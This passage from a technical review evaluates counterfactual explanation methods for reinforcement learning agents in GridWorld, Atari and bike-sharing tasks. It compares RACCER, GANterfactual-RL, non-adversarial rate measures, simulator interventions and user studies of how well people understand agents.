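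The tests used two small worlds. In Stochastic GridWorld, a board of 5 by 5 squares, the agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they may grow back after the agent has chopped them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid on which it sometimes fails to move because of ice. These are the results for fully trained agents:

| | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
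|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual produced (%) | 100 | 75 | 100 | 81 |
| Realistic (%) | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Validity (%) | 58 | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| Features changed (%) | 19 | 11 | 61 | 14 |
| Reachability | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

RACCER's perfect scores for realism and validity follow from its design, since the simulator produces every state and the search discards those that miss the target action. The last three rows are also a weaker comparison than they seem. The evaluation looked for each of the generator's states in a tree of up to 20 actions and assigned the worst possible value, 1, to those it didn't find, which were nearly all of them. Some of these states may be impossible to reach, but others may be reachable and missing from the tree, since six actions allow about 3.7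 quadrillion sequences of length 20.

RACCER's own counterfactuals are not especially typical of the agent. A fidelity score of 0.79 means that the agent would follow the route with an average probability of only 0.21.

In GridWorld, RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 states. In 80 of these, the agent would never choose the target action, for example moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. Finding nothing is the right result in those cases, and it is more informative than the picture a generator would produce anyway. In the other 43, or 8.6 per cent of all states, the search missed a possible counterfactual. In Frozen Lake, it missed one in only 5 of 400 cases, or 1.25 per cent.

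The generator did worse on agents with a tenth of the training. Only 47 per cent of its GridWorld states were realistic, and its validity in Frozen Lake fell to 20 per cent. *RACCER* concludes that its method performed about as well as before. That is true of the quality of the counterfactuals, but the method found fewer of them. In Frozen Lake, the share of states with a counterfactual fell from 81 to 44 per cent. This gap matters because developers most need to understand poorly trained agents.

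### Four methods on a bike-sharing scheme

Both worlds are tiny. Gajcin and colleagues tested the numerical version of GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER on a larger problem, their simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. They picked 100 of 306 states for having a best action much better than the worst.

The two new versions of RACCER replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 action sequences and recombines the best ones over 24 generations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the current state, as the original does. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for a different past that would have led to a different decision now. In principle, it could show that an agent went right because it had picked up a key earlier.

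| Method | Numbers changed (%) | Seconds per counterfactual | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 69 | under 0.001 | about 14 hours |
| RACCER, tree search | 31 | 191 | none |
| RACCER-Advance | 57 | 35 | none |
| RACCER-Rewind | 59 | 71 | none |

The three searches and the generator each produced a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states, when any change of action counted as a success. Their proximity scores were also similar, between 0.56 and 0.57. Each method returned only one counterfactual per state, so a user would not learn whether the action also had other causes.

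Only the generator broke the rules of the scheme, but the searches were slow. At 191 seconds each, 100 explanations from the tree search take more than five hours. Counting its training time, the generator becomes faster than the tree search after about 260 explanations, but it overtakes RACCER-Advance only after about 1,400. RACCER-Advance, the faster search, changed about 22 of the 38 numbers, almost twice as many as the tree search.

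All three searches also need a simulator that can be set to any state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to theirs. The designers of a robot or a car could do the same in simulation, but nobody can set real traffic to a chosen state.

### What a reachable state can hide

A reachable state can't be an artefact of image generation, because no generator was involved. In an Atari game it would also come with four genuine frames, so the agent would see things move. This removes two of the problems with generated images, but the agent can still make mistakes. With six actions, 300 rounds of search produce about 1,800 states. If the agent chooses the target action by mistake in one state out of a hundred, around 18 of the candidates are mistakes, and RACCER will return one of them if it is the easiest to reach. Running the sequence ten times won't filter these out, because a network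 that errs in a given state will err there every time.

Even when the choice is no accident, the agent may be responding to something incidental. Suppose a GridWorld has an agent, a tree and a dragon on three squares in a row, in that order. The agent has to chop the tree before it can shoot the dragon. A lamp in the corner of the board is off when the game starts, alternates between on and off at every step, and has no effect on anything. The agent chops and then shoots. It may have learned to shoot when the path is clear, or to shoot when the lamp is on, and in nearly every game the two rules lead to the same moves.

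Suppose the agent learned the lamp rule, and someone asks why it chops instead of shooting. RACCER tries the sequence "chop" and reaches a state with no tree and the lamp on. That state is one step away, the agent's own policy leads to it, and the agent always shoots there. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agent shoots because the tree is gone.

Another state would expose the lamp rule. If the tree grows back at once, say in one case out of ten, then "chop" leads to a state in which only the lamp has changed. The tree is still in place, but the lamp is on, and the agent shoots at the tree. RACCER would not rank this state above the one without the tree, because its three measures depend on the sequence of actions, which is the same in both cases, and none of them counts how many features have changed. The search would usually find the state without the tree and show that one. Training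 does little to correct the lamp rule, because the wasted shot adds only one step. The fidelity measure might even make such errors harder to find, because it favours the agent's usual routes, where features that occurred together in training still do.

The other difficulty is that acting changes several things at once. Consider a corridor of five squares with a key at the left end, a locked door at the right end and the agent in the middle. The agent moves left, and we want to know why it doesn't move right. The shortest route to a state in which it moves right is to go left twice and pick up the key. In that state the agent stands on a different square, holds the key, and sees no key on the floor. Any one of these changes, or any combination of them, could be the reason it moves right, so there are seven possibilities. For example, it may move right only because its new square has a wall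 to the left.

The tree search made 12 changes on average in the bike-sharing scheme, which gives 4,095 possible combinations of changes, and RACCER-Advance's 22 give more than four million. The Pacman agent would raise the same problem. It can't remove the ghost at will, so a reachable counterfactual would usually show the ghost in another corridor, Pacman in another place and several pills gone.

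If the agent walks back to the middle of the corridor with the key and still moves right, its position was not the reason. RACCER would not choose this longer route, because it takes five actions instead of three. No route can separate the other two changes, because the key leaves the floor at the moment the agent picks it up. To find out which of them matters, someone has to edit the state by hand, for instance by putting the key back on the floor while the agent is still holding it. The agent could never reach that state by acting. The answer makes no difference to what the agent does as long as the level contains one key, but if someone adds a second, it could determine whether the agent heads for the door with the first key or turns back for the other.

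## Which tests separate real decision factors from exploited weaknesses?

A *decision factor* is a nameable property of the situation that, when changed, reliably changes the agent's action. Validity, proximity and sparsity can't establish that a counterfactual changes a decision factor, because an adversarial example can score well on all three. The earlier linear agent turns right when about 100 scattered pixels out of 7,056 switch between black and white. That edit is valid and scores 0.986 on both proximity and sparsity. Erasing an 8-by-8-pixel ghost from a screen of the same size would score about 0.991.

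A correct explanation can also score badly on proximity. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge the brightness of a small square on a plain background in artificial images. In the training images, the background's brightness varied with the square's, and the classifier learned to use the background. A faithful counterfactual for this classifier therefore has to change nearly every pixel. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) leave proximity out of their evaluation in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They argue that an edit that spreads many small changes over an image scores well on proximity but tells the user nothing.

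### Three conditions and a second network

In place of proximity, the 2026 paper sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual x′ of an image x:

- *On the manifold*: x′ ∈ M, where M is the set of natural images.
- *Stable nearby*: every natural image within a small distance r of x′ gets the same class as x′.
- *Aligned with the decision boundary*: |cos(x − x′, w)| ≈ 1, where w is the direction at right angles to the boundary, in which the classifier's score changes fastest.

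The second condition would catch some mistakes that checking realism alone would miss. Suppose the Pacman agent turns right at one junction because Ms Pacman's mouth is closed, but only when the pills are in exactly their current positions. The screens with her mouth open and closed are both real, but eating one pill elsewhere would remove the effect.

The third condition is risky on its own. In the linear agent, the nearly invisible change to every pixel has a cosine of exactly 1 with the weights, while removing a 64-pixel ghost could reach at most 0.095. Alignment is informative only when we compare realistic changes with one another.

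Nobody can check these conditions directly, because nobody has a complete description of M. Both papers therefore use a substitute, the *non-adversarial rate* or NA. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the first, starting from different random weights, and test the counterfactuals on both:

NA = N_both / N_flipped

N_flipped is the number of counterfactuals that change the first network's answer, and N_both is the number that change both networks' answers. The second network is a distilled copy of the first, trained on the first network's answers rather than on the original task.

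Testing the same change on a copy of the agent trained from different starting values should expose accidents of one set of weights, such as the linear agent's response to its black border. The copy would probably not react to the same border pattern.

NA ignores failed attempts, so the 2026 paper also reports the *non-adversarial flip rate*, or NAFR, over all N images:

NAFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ] · 1[f₂(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

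Here f is the tested network, f₂ is the copy, and y′ᵢ is the target class. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The 2025 benchmark compares four explanation methods on six combinations of task and classifier. In four of the six, Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data, so they knew what the classifier was likely to rely on. In one, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to photographs of smiling people. In another, all the tissue samples with tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of images whose class the method changed, and the second is NA:

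| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, no shortcut | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Smiling, with tag | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Brightness of the square | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tumour | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

With the tag, DiME changed the classifier's answer for 89 per cent of the images, but only about one in eight of those changes also worked on the copy. Judged by validity alone, DiME would have looked nearly as good as SCE. ACE's perfect NA on the squares means little because it is based on only the 3 per cent of images for which the method worked.

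SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method, and it had the highest NA in four of the six combinations. It uses an image generator to keep the search close to realistic images. When they removed the generator, NA on the squares fell from 96 to 41 per cent, so realism filters out many adversarial edits, though it can't guarantee a real reason. But SCE also searches on a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier, so its pictures may do well on a second distilled copy partly because the method and the test are alike.

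Another measure in the 2025 paper tests whether the counterfactuals change the feature that the classifier mainly uses. It divides how often they change mainly that feature by how often the feature dominates the classifier's decisions. On the squares, where the background dominated, SCE scored 104 per cent, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. DiME changed the classifier's answer for about a third of the pictures, but the background was not the main thing it changed in them. This measure is more informative than NA because it compares the explanation with something known about the classifier, but it requires someone to know the candidate features beforehand.

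### Adversarial examples transfer, and some real reasons don't

A pattern that fools one network often fools others, as Huang and colleagues found for Atari policies and Bender and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass both NA and NAFR.

They therefore give more weight to a practical measure, *gain*. A teacher, usually a classifier trained on unbiased data, picks out the counterfactuals that changed only an irrelevant feature. The original classifier then trains on these with their original labels, and gain is the percentage of its errors that disappear. One of their tests used a classifier for blond hair that had learned to rely partly on whether the person was a man. Three of the six methods compare as follows:

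| Method | NA (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 95.4 | 5.0 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 82.7 | 35.5 |

DiDAE had the lowest NA of the three methods and produced the most useful pictures. This result calls for some caution because DiDAE is the 2026 paper's own method, but the pictures support it. SCE often painted masks and textures over the faces, which fooled both the classifier and its copy. Gain would be hard to compute for most game agents, since no teacher knows the right action on every screen.

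NA can also reject a true explanation. One example is the GridWorld agent that shoots at the dragon whenever a lamp is on. A copy that learns from the agent's choices could instead learn to shoot when the path is clear, since the two rules nearly always agree. Switching on the lamp with a tree still in the way would then change the agent's action but not the copy's. NA would classify this edit as adversarial, although it shows what the agent responds to. An agent retrained from scratch is even less likely to share the lamp rule, because it doesn't imitate the first agent.

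A low NA therefore suggests, but does not prove, an accident of one network's weights. A high NA suggests a shared pattern, though people may not be able to recognise it. Both papers test only image classifiers, so it is unknown how often counterfactuals for agents would pass.

The 2026 paper includes a more direct test, which applies a given direction of change to many images. To check the test on a case with a known answer, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only pictures of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. They then ranked thousands of possible directions by how often drawing each one into a picture changed the classifier's answer. A change also had to show up when a separate network re-read the finished picture.

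The water jet came first. A simplified model of the classifier predicted that it would change the answer for 444 images, and 92 of these passed the full check. For another direction, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 changes, and only 4 passed. Redrawing the images remains a weak point, because in a similar test with railway cars, adding "tracks" often changed the whole scene.

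### Changing the game instead of the picture

A simulator can move one object and redraw the screen by the game's rules. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used this to test claims based on saliency maps. The paper found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty gave a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

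Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to a game screen:

- A *distortion* changes pixels but not the state of the game. Adversarial noise is the standard example.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the concept under study intact, as when someone mirrors the whole board.
- A *fat-hand* change alters the thing under study and other relevant things with it, as when someone moves the player to a new place.

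Many generated counterfactuals combine a visible change to the game with a distortion. The states RACCER reaches by taking actions in the game have no distortion, but they are often fat-hand changes, which alter other factors along with the intended one.

The three experiments used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the state. The first concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and a saliency map that lit up around the tunnel seemed to confirm this. Atrey and colleagues tested the map by shifting the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so the map depended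 on where the tunnel was. This discredits the map as evidence of aiming, but the agent might still aim, since the experiment didn't measure the paddle's movements.

The second experiment did measure play. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
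- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

All four changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed its play. So the agent responded to the score display, which a human player could ignore. When a generated counterfactual changes the score, as CSE's did in Pong, it would be a mistake to dismiss the change as a drawing error without testing it.

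The saliency of the score stayed nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly. It is less clear *how* the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used it as a kind of clock to track which move comes next on a memorised route. But a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in the game, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar screen. Making equally large changes to another part of the display would help test this.

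The third experiment shows why observation can't replace intervention. Enemies seemed to be more salient when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies in Amidar became slightly more salient as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between saliency and distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero.

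### Pong agents that follow the opponent

The clearest example of a real but unexpected decision factor comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They read a Pong agent's tree and found that the agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

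This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested whether agents with ordinary deep networks do the same. They made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so these agents had appeared to play sensibly.

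Making the opponent invisible leaves some doubt, since the agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle and the unfamiliar image may have confused them. Delfosse and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the game is too hard without seeing the opponent. They retrained the decision-tree agent without the opponent in its inputs, and it played well both in normal Pong and against the invisible opponent.

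A "lazy" opponent makes a better test. It stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit the ball back. Everything stays visible, and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report scores for this version, on Pong's scale from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
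|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The names stand for different training algorithms. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score hardly changed, and the small drop could be due to chance. Two other PPO agents, which were given pictures showing only the game's objects, fell only from 18 and 19 to 12.

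These results also bear on the transfer objection. For the PPO agent, "it moved down because the opponent's paddle was lower" is probably a true explanation on many screens. The same edit to the paddle's position might not change IMPALA's action, even though both agents learned the same game. A test that accepted only reasons shared by all agents would then reject the PPO explanation, which is one of the best-supported findings about any of them.

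### Agents that fail at easier games

The lazy opponent is one of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games in HackAtari, a collection that Blüml and colleagues made by overwriting values in the games' memory while the games run. An agent that fails in a harder game may fail just because the game is too hard for it, so they looked mainly for variations that should be no harder than the original.

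To check this, they had about 130 people practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People did better in the variation in 13 games, including Pong. They did slightly worse in BankHeist, where police cars chase the player constantly, and clearly worse in a new Ms Pacman maze, so not all 15 variations seem to be simplifications. The agents, by contrast, lost much of their score in most games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

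Some of these failures come from changes that would hardly matter to a person. In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's score stayed about the same. In Boxing, making the player's figure red lowered PPO's score from 99 to −1. The game's own program drew the shifted shields, though someone who saw them as a counterfactual might take them for an adversarial example.

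A drop in the score doesn't by itself reveal the reason for it. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and stopping all the cars should make this trivial. The numbers below are the scores of two agents in the original and in two versions with stopped cars:

| Agent | Original | All cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

Where the cars stand apparently matters as well as whether they move, and the two agents differ in which positions they can handle. In the middle column, PPO appears to depend on moving cars and IMPALA does not, but in the last column the opposite appears true.

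In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Without the monkeys and their coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys therefore removed the agent's main source of points. This drop calls for caution because the agent may well have responded to monkeys just as its behaviour suggested, in pursuit of a goal that the game's makers didn't intend.

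Scores also add up the effects of thousands of actions, and one early mistake can lead to situations the agent has never encountered. A counterfactual is a claim about a single action, so it should be tested on single actions.

### The tests combined on an invented Pong agent

Suppose a Pong agent moves up, and a generator produces a counterfactual in which the agent moves down. The visible difference is that the opponent's paddle is 20 pixels lower, but thousands of other pixels also differ by a few grey levels. All the numbers that follow are invented.

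The first step is to describe the visible change and write down a prediction before testing it: "If the opponent's paddle drops from above the agent's paddle to below it, the agent will move down instead of up." A vaguer statement, such as "the agent pays attention to the opponent", would fit almost any result.

Next, we collect one state from each of 1,000 games, so that no single game dominates the result. In each state, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both up to 10 pixels higher than the agent's paddle, and the agent gives "up" a probability of at least 80 per cent. The probability threshold excludes near-ties, where almost any edit could change the decision. The simulator then lowers the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels in all four frames, which preserves its motion, and changes nothing else.

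We also need changes of equal size for comparison. If the paddle is 4 pixels wide and 16 high, lowering it by 20 changes 128 pixels in each frame. One comparison recolours 128 random pixels by the same amount. Another raises the same paddle by 20 pixels, which also changes 128 pixels but shouldn't make the agent move down. Moving the ball tests the most obvious rival explanation.

| Change | Agent moves down (of 1,000 states) |
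|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Opponent's paddle 20 pixels lower | 620 |
| Opponent's paddle 20 pixels higher | 25 |
| 128 random pixels recoloured | 15 |
| Ball 20 pixels lower | 90 |
| Ball and opponent's paddle both 20 pixels lower | 960 |

The margin of error on the 620 is about 30 either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The opponent's paddle is a stronger decision factor for this agent than the ball. The ball also affects the agent's decisions, because in at least 250 states the agent moved down only when both the paddle and the ball had moved.

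This result is about the policy, and the generated picture may still have changed the action for another reason. Random pixel changes are a poor comparison for the picture's faint changes, because the generator may have learned which faint changes affect the agent. We therefore take 200 generated counterfactuals in which the opponent's paddle is visibly lower and the agent moves down, and split each edit into two versions. One has only the lower paddle, drawn by the simulator. The other keeps all the generator's other changes but returns the paddle to its original position. The generator has to draw all four frames, because losing the motion between them could itself change the action.

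*Why the Agent Made that Decision* applies a similar two-sided standard to saliency maps: the highlighted features should be enough to produce the action, and without them the agent should no longer choose it. Suppose the 200 pictures divide like this:

| What makes the agent move down | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Only the lower paddle | 118 |
| Only the rest of the edit | 22 |
| Either one alone | 10 |
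| Only both together | 50 |

The explanation "because the opponent's paddle was lower" is false for 22 of the pictures, even though the paddle is a real decision factor in most states. A viewer would correctly conclude from these pictures that the paddle matters to the agent, but the pictures changed the agent's action for a different reason. In another game, the same generator could just as easily give the viewer a false belief about a different object.

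Finally, we train five new agents from different random weights and repeat the simulator test on each, using states in which that agent clearly prefers to go up. This is practical for Atari games, since Blüml and colleagues needed about four to six hours to train most of their PPO agents. If the lower paddle makes the five agents move down in 640, 580, 710, 40 and 660 of 1,000 states, then normal training in Pong tends to produce this habit, but not always. The fourth agent's result is not evidence against the explanation of the original agent.

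We also show the new agents the 22 edits that worked without the paddle. If these edits rarely change what the new agents do, the edits probably exploited a quirk of the first agent's weights.

Other results would have called for other conclusions:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The named change works in most states and the comparison changes don't, but no retrained agent reacts to it | A real decision factor that is peculiar to this agent |
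| The named change works only in the original state | A true statement about one moment, which predicts little else |
| The named change and the random changes work about equally often | The agent is fragile in these states, and the picture explains nothing |
| The named change rarely works, and the rest of the edit works on this agent only | An exploited weakness, probably an accident of the weights |
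| The named change rarely works, and the rest of the edit also works on retrained agents | A shared pattern that people can't see |
| Neither part works alone, but the whole edit does | The agent responds to a combination, and part of it still has no name |

A shared but invisible pattern may be either a useful signal or a common weakness of such networks. To tell which, we can also measure how strongly it appears in ordinary frames of the game. If its strength varies between frames and helps predict the agent's next move, even when the ball and paddles are in the same places, the agent probably uses it in normal play, as with the faint fringe beside a Pacman ghost. If the pattern never appears in ordinary frames, it can't have influenced any move the agent made in a real game.

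## Do people learn the truth about an agent from counterfactuals?

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether a Pong agent responds to its opponent's paddle, but they need a user study to find out what people believe after seeing a counterfactual. The few such studies of agents show that people can reach a true conclusion from mostly wrong pictures and can also become confused by correct ones.

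### Finding the agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues built a flaw into an agent and asked people to find it. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, one that saw the whole screen and one that saw it with its own ship masked out. Other flaws had been too obvious. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. The agent that couldn't see its ship didn't reveal its flaw this way, and its average score was almost equal to the normal agent's.

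Sixty people took part, none of them experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing. They then said which agent had a malfunction, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After that, they went through 20 of the agents' decisions, ten per agent. Each came with the original screen, a counterfactual screen and a picture highlighting the differences. For each decision, they ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart totalling their ticks and answered the original questions again.

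Half of the participants saw pictures generated by CSE, the method that redraws a screen from changed action probabilities. The other half saw real frames from a recording of 25 million. For each decision, Olson and colleagues picked the frame that was closest to the original, as measured inside the agent's network, among those where the agent had taken a different action. The table gives the number of people out of 30:

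| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Right agent and right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE, before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| CSE, after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

With CSE, correct identification rose from 57 to 90 per cent, and 60 per cent of the group named the flaw. The gain of ten people is unlikely to be due to chance. With real frames, identification fell from 63 to 47 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the number who named the flaw was close to the roughly four expected from guessing. The paper states in one passage that both kinds of picture made people significantly more successful, but its own counts show that fewer people were correct with the real frames.

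### Why pictures that failed could still help

The CSE pictures were poor counterfactuals. When Huber and colleagues later tested the method on the same flawed agent, only 17 per cent of its pictures produced the target action, about the same as chance. The pictures in the user study may have done somewhat better, because Olson and colleagues chose the target actions that required the largest internal change. Even so, most participants probably found the flaw with the help of pictures that were wrong about the decisions they were meant to explain.

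The ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's pictures, and this was the clue to the flaw. CSE's generator learns what the screen tends to look like for given action probabilities. When the normal agent is likely to move right, its ship tends to be in certain places, so changing the probabilities also changes where the generator draws the ship. The flawed agent chose its actions without seeing the ship, so its probabilities carried little information about the ship's position, and the generator left the ship where it was.

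One picture with a motionless ship is weak evidence that the agent can't see the ship, but ten can be strong evidence. Suppose the generator moves the ship in 60 per cent of its pictures for an agent that can see it. The ship would then stay still in 40 per cent of the pictures, so one such picture would be unremarkable. If the pictures are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The chart made this pattern easier to notice by turning 20 separate impressions into a count for each object, and several participants said the chart strongly influenced their answer.

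So the pictures were informative as a set, even though most would have failed individually. They showed that the agent's actions didn't depend on where the ship was, but not what would have changed any particular action. The question participants had to answer happened to require only the first of these.

The same clue would mislead people about other agents. Barriers in Space Invaders never move, so finding them in the same place in every picture wouldn't show that an agent ignores them. In Pong, people would probably make the opposite mistake. Delfosse and colleagues found agents that follow the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball, but the paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. A generator that draws what usually accompanies an action would move both. Viewers would see the ball change in nearly every picture and wrongly conclude that the agent relies on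 it.

The real frames didn't help people find the flaw, even though the agent really had acted differently in each of them, apart from any random moves in the recording. They also looked more realistic than the CSE screens. In a separate study, 30 people rated screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), and real frames averaged 4.97, compared with 4.00 for CSE.

A likely explanation is that Olson and colleagues selected frames that produced similar activity in the agent's network. The flawed agent's network received no image of the ship, so its activity could reflect the ship's position only indirectly, for example through the ship's shots. Two frames could therefore count as similar even with the ship at opposite ends of the screen. If so, the ship would have changed position *more* in the flawed agent's pictures. One of the published examples for the flawed agent does show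 the ship in a new place, and Olson and colleagues note that this hides the flaw. Other frames differed from the original in many ways, with whole groups of enemies added or removed.

### Other ways to pick the right agent

People may also have found the flawed agent without understanding anything about it. Olson and colleagues used a stronger generator setting for that agent, which also distorts the screen more. Participants looking for a malfunction could have picked the agent whose pictures looked stranger.

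The results are consistent with this. Of the 27 people who picked the right agent after seeing the CSE pictures, nine did not name the right flaw. Distorted pictures might explain those nine people's choices, but they can't easily explain why the other 18 named the ship, since general distortion wouldn't single out one of the four objects. The stronger setting could still have helped those 18 indirectly, by making everything except the ship change more.

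A simple control would show people two sets of pictures of the *same* healthy agent, one made at each setting. If most people called the agent in the stronger-setting pictures flawed, that would show that distortion alone can influence their answers. It would also help to include pairs in which neither agent has a flaw. Olson and colleagues' participants always chose between a healthy agent and a malfunctioning one, so the study couldn't measure how often counterfactuals make people see a flaw that isn't there.

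### Recognising what an agent is after

Huber and colleagues set a harder task, in which all three agents worked properly but had learned to play Ms Pacman for different rewards. One was rewarded with the game's ordinary points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts, another only for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked up to two objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pacman as well didn't lose them the point, since every agent needs to know where Pacman is.

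One group saw only the original moments and scored an average of 0.80 out of 3. Another also saw CSE pictures and averaged 1.18. A third saw pictures from GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues' own method, and averaged 1.65. Someone who named one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6, so people learned little from the original moments alone.

The puzzle from Space Invaders reappears here. The group that saw CSE's pictures scored higher than the group without counterfactuals, even though CSE's validity for these agents was also close to chance and Huber and colleagues had predicted that its pictures would mislead people. The third group did best, but the pictures it saw also failed to produce the target action about half the time.

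Exclusions make the comparison less reliable. Each group began with 30 people recruited online. All 30 remained in the group without counterfactuals, but only 28 in the CSE group and 23 in the best-scoring group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which removed inattentive people only from the two groups that had them. Exclusions can't explain the whole effect, because the best-scoring group would still have averaged 1.27 if all seven people excluded from it had scored zero. But the same calculation gives an average of 1.10 for CSE, so the advantage of one kind of counterfactual over the other is less certain than the advantage of having counterfactuals at all.

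Huber and colleagues decided which answers were correct by inferring what mattered to each agent from its reward. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, since Pong agents are rewarded for getting the ball past the opponent and can still learn to watch the opponent's paddle. Olson and colleagues' answer was more certain, because an agent can't respond directly to an object it never sees.

Better understanding didn't help people choose between agents. For each pair of agents, participants said which one they would send to score more points and which to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game, because people often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points. In Ms Pacman, an aggressive agent may collect more, because eating blue ghosts earns many points.

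### Predicting the next move

Another way to test people's understanding is to ask them to predict what the agent will do next. Olson and colleagues decided against this for Atari games, citing an earlier study in which people who used explanations to predict an agent's actions sometimes did worse than random guessing. Prediction is easier in a small world with simple rules. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) used this test in the GridWorld where an agent chops down obstacles and shoots a dragon.

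Gajcin recruited 153 people, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. Of these, 63 saw counterfactuals from RACCER, which finds them by acting in the simulator, and 58 saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with counterfactuals and then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without them. They predicted correctly 76.2 per cent of the time with RACCER and 70.9 per cent with GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant but is only about one more correct answer out of 20.

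All the counterfactuals in this comparison were valid, so the study is better evidence of the benefit of reachable states than of the harm done by false counterfactuals. It also had no group without counterfactuals. The training examples showed the agent's actual moves, and anyone who understood the game could guess that a good agent would shoot when it had a clear line to the dragon. People might have predicted 70 per cent of the moves without any counterfactuals, or only 50 per cent.

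Even near-perfect predictions might not show that people had learned the agent's real reason. The invented agent from earlier shoots whenever a lamp is on, in a game where the lamp is nearly always on when the path is clear. A participant who believed that the agent was checking the path would predict almost all of its moves correctly. Gajcin drew the training and test states at random from the same set of 20, so a coincidence that held in training would usually have held in the test too. The test would have to include states with a clear path and the lamp off to expose the false belief.

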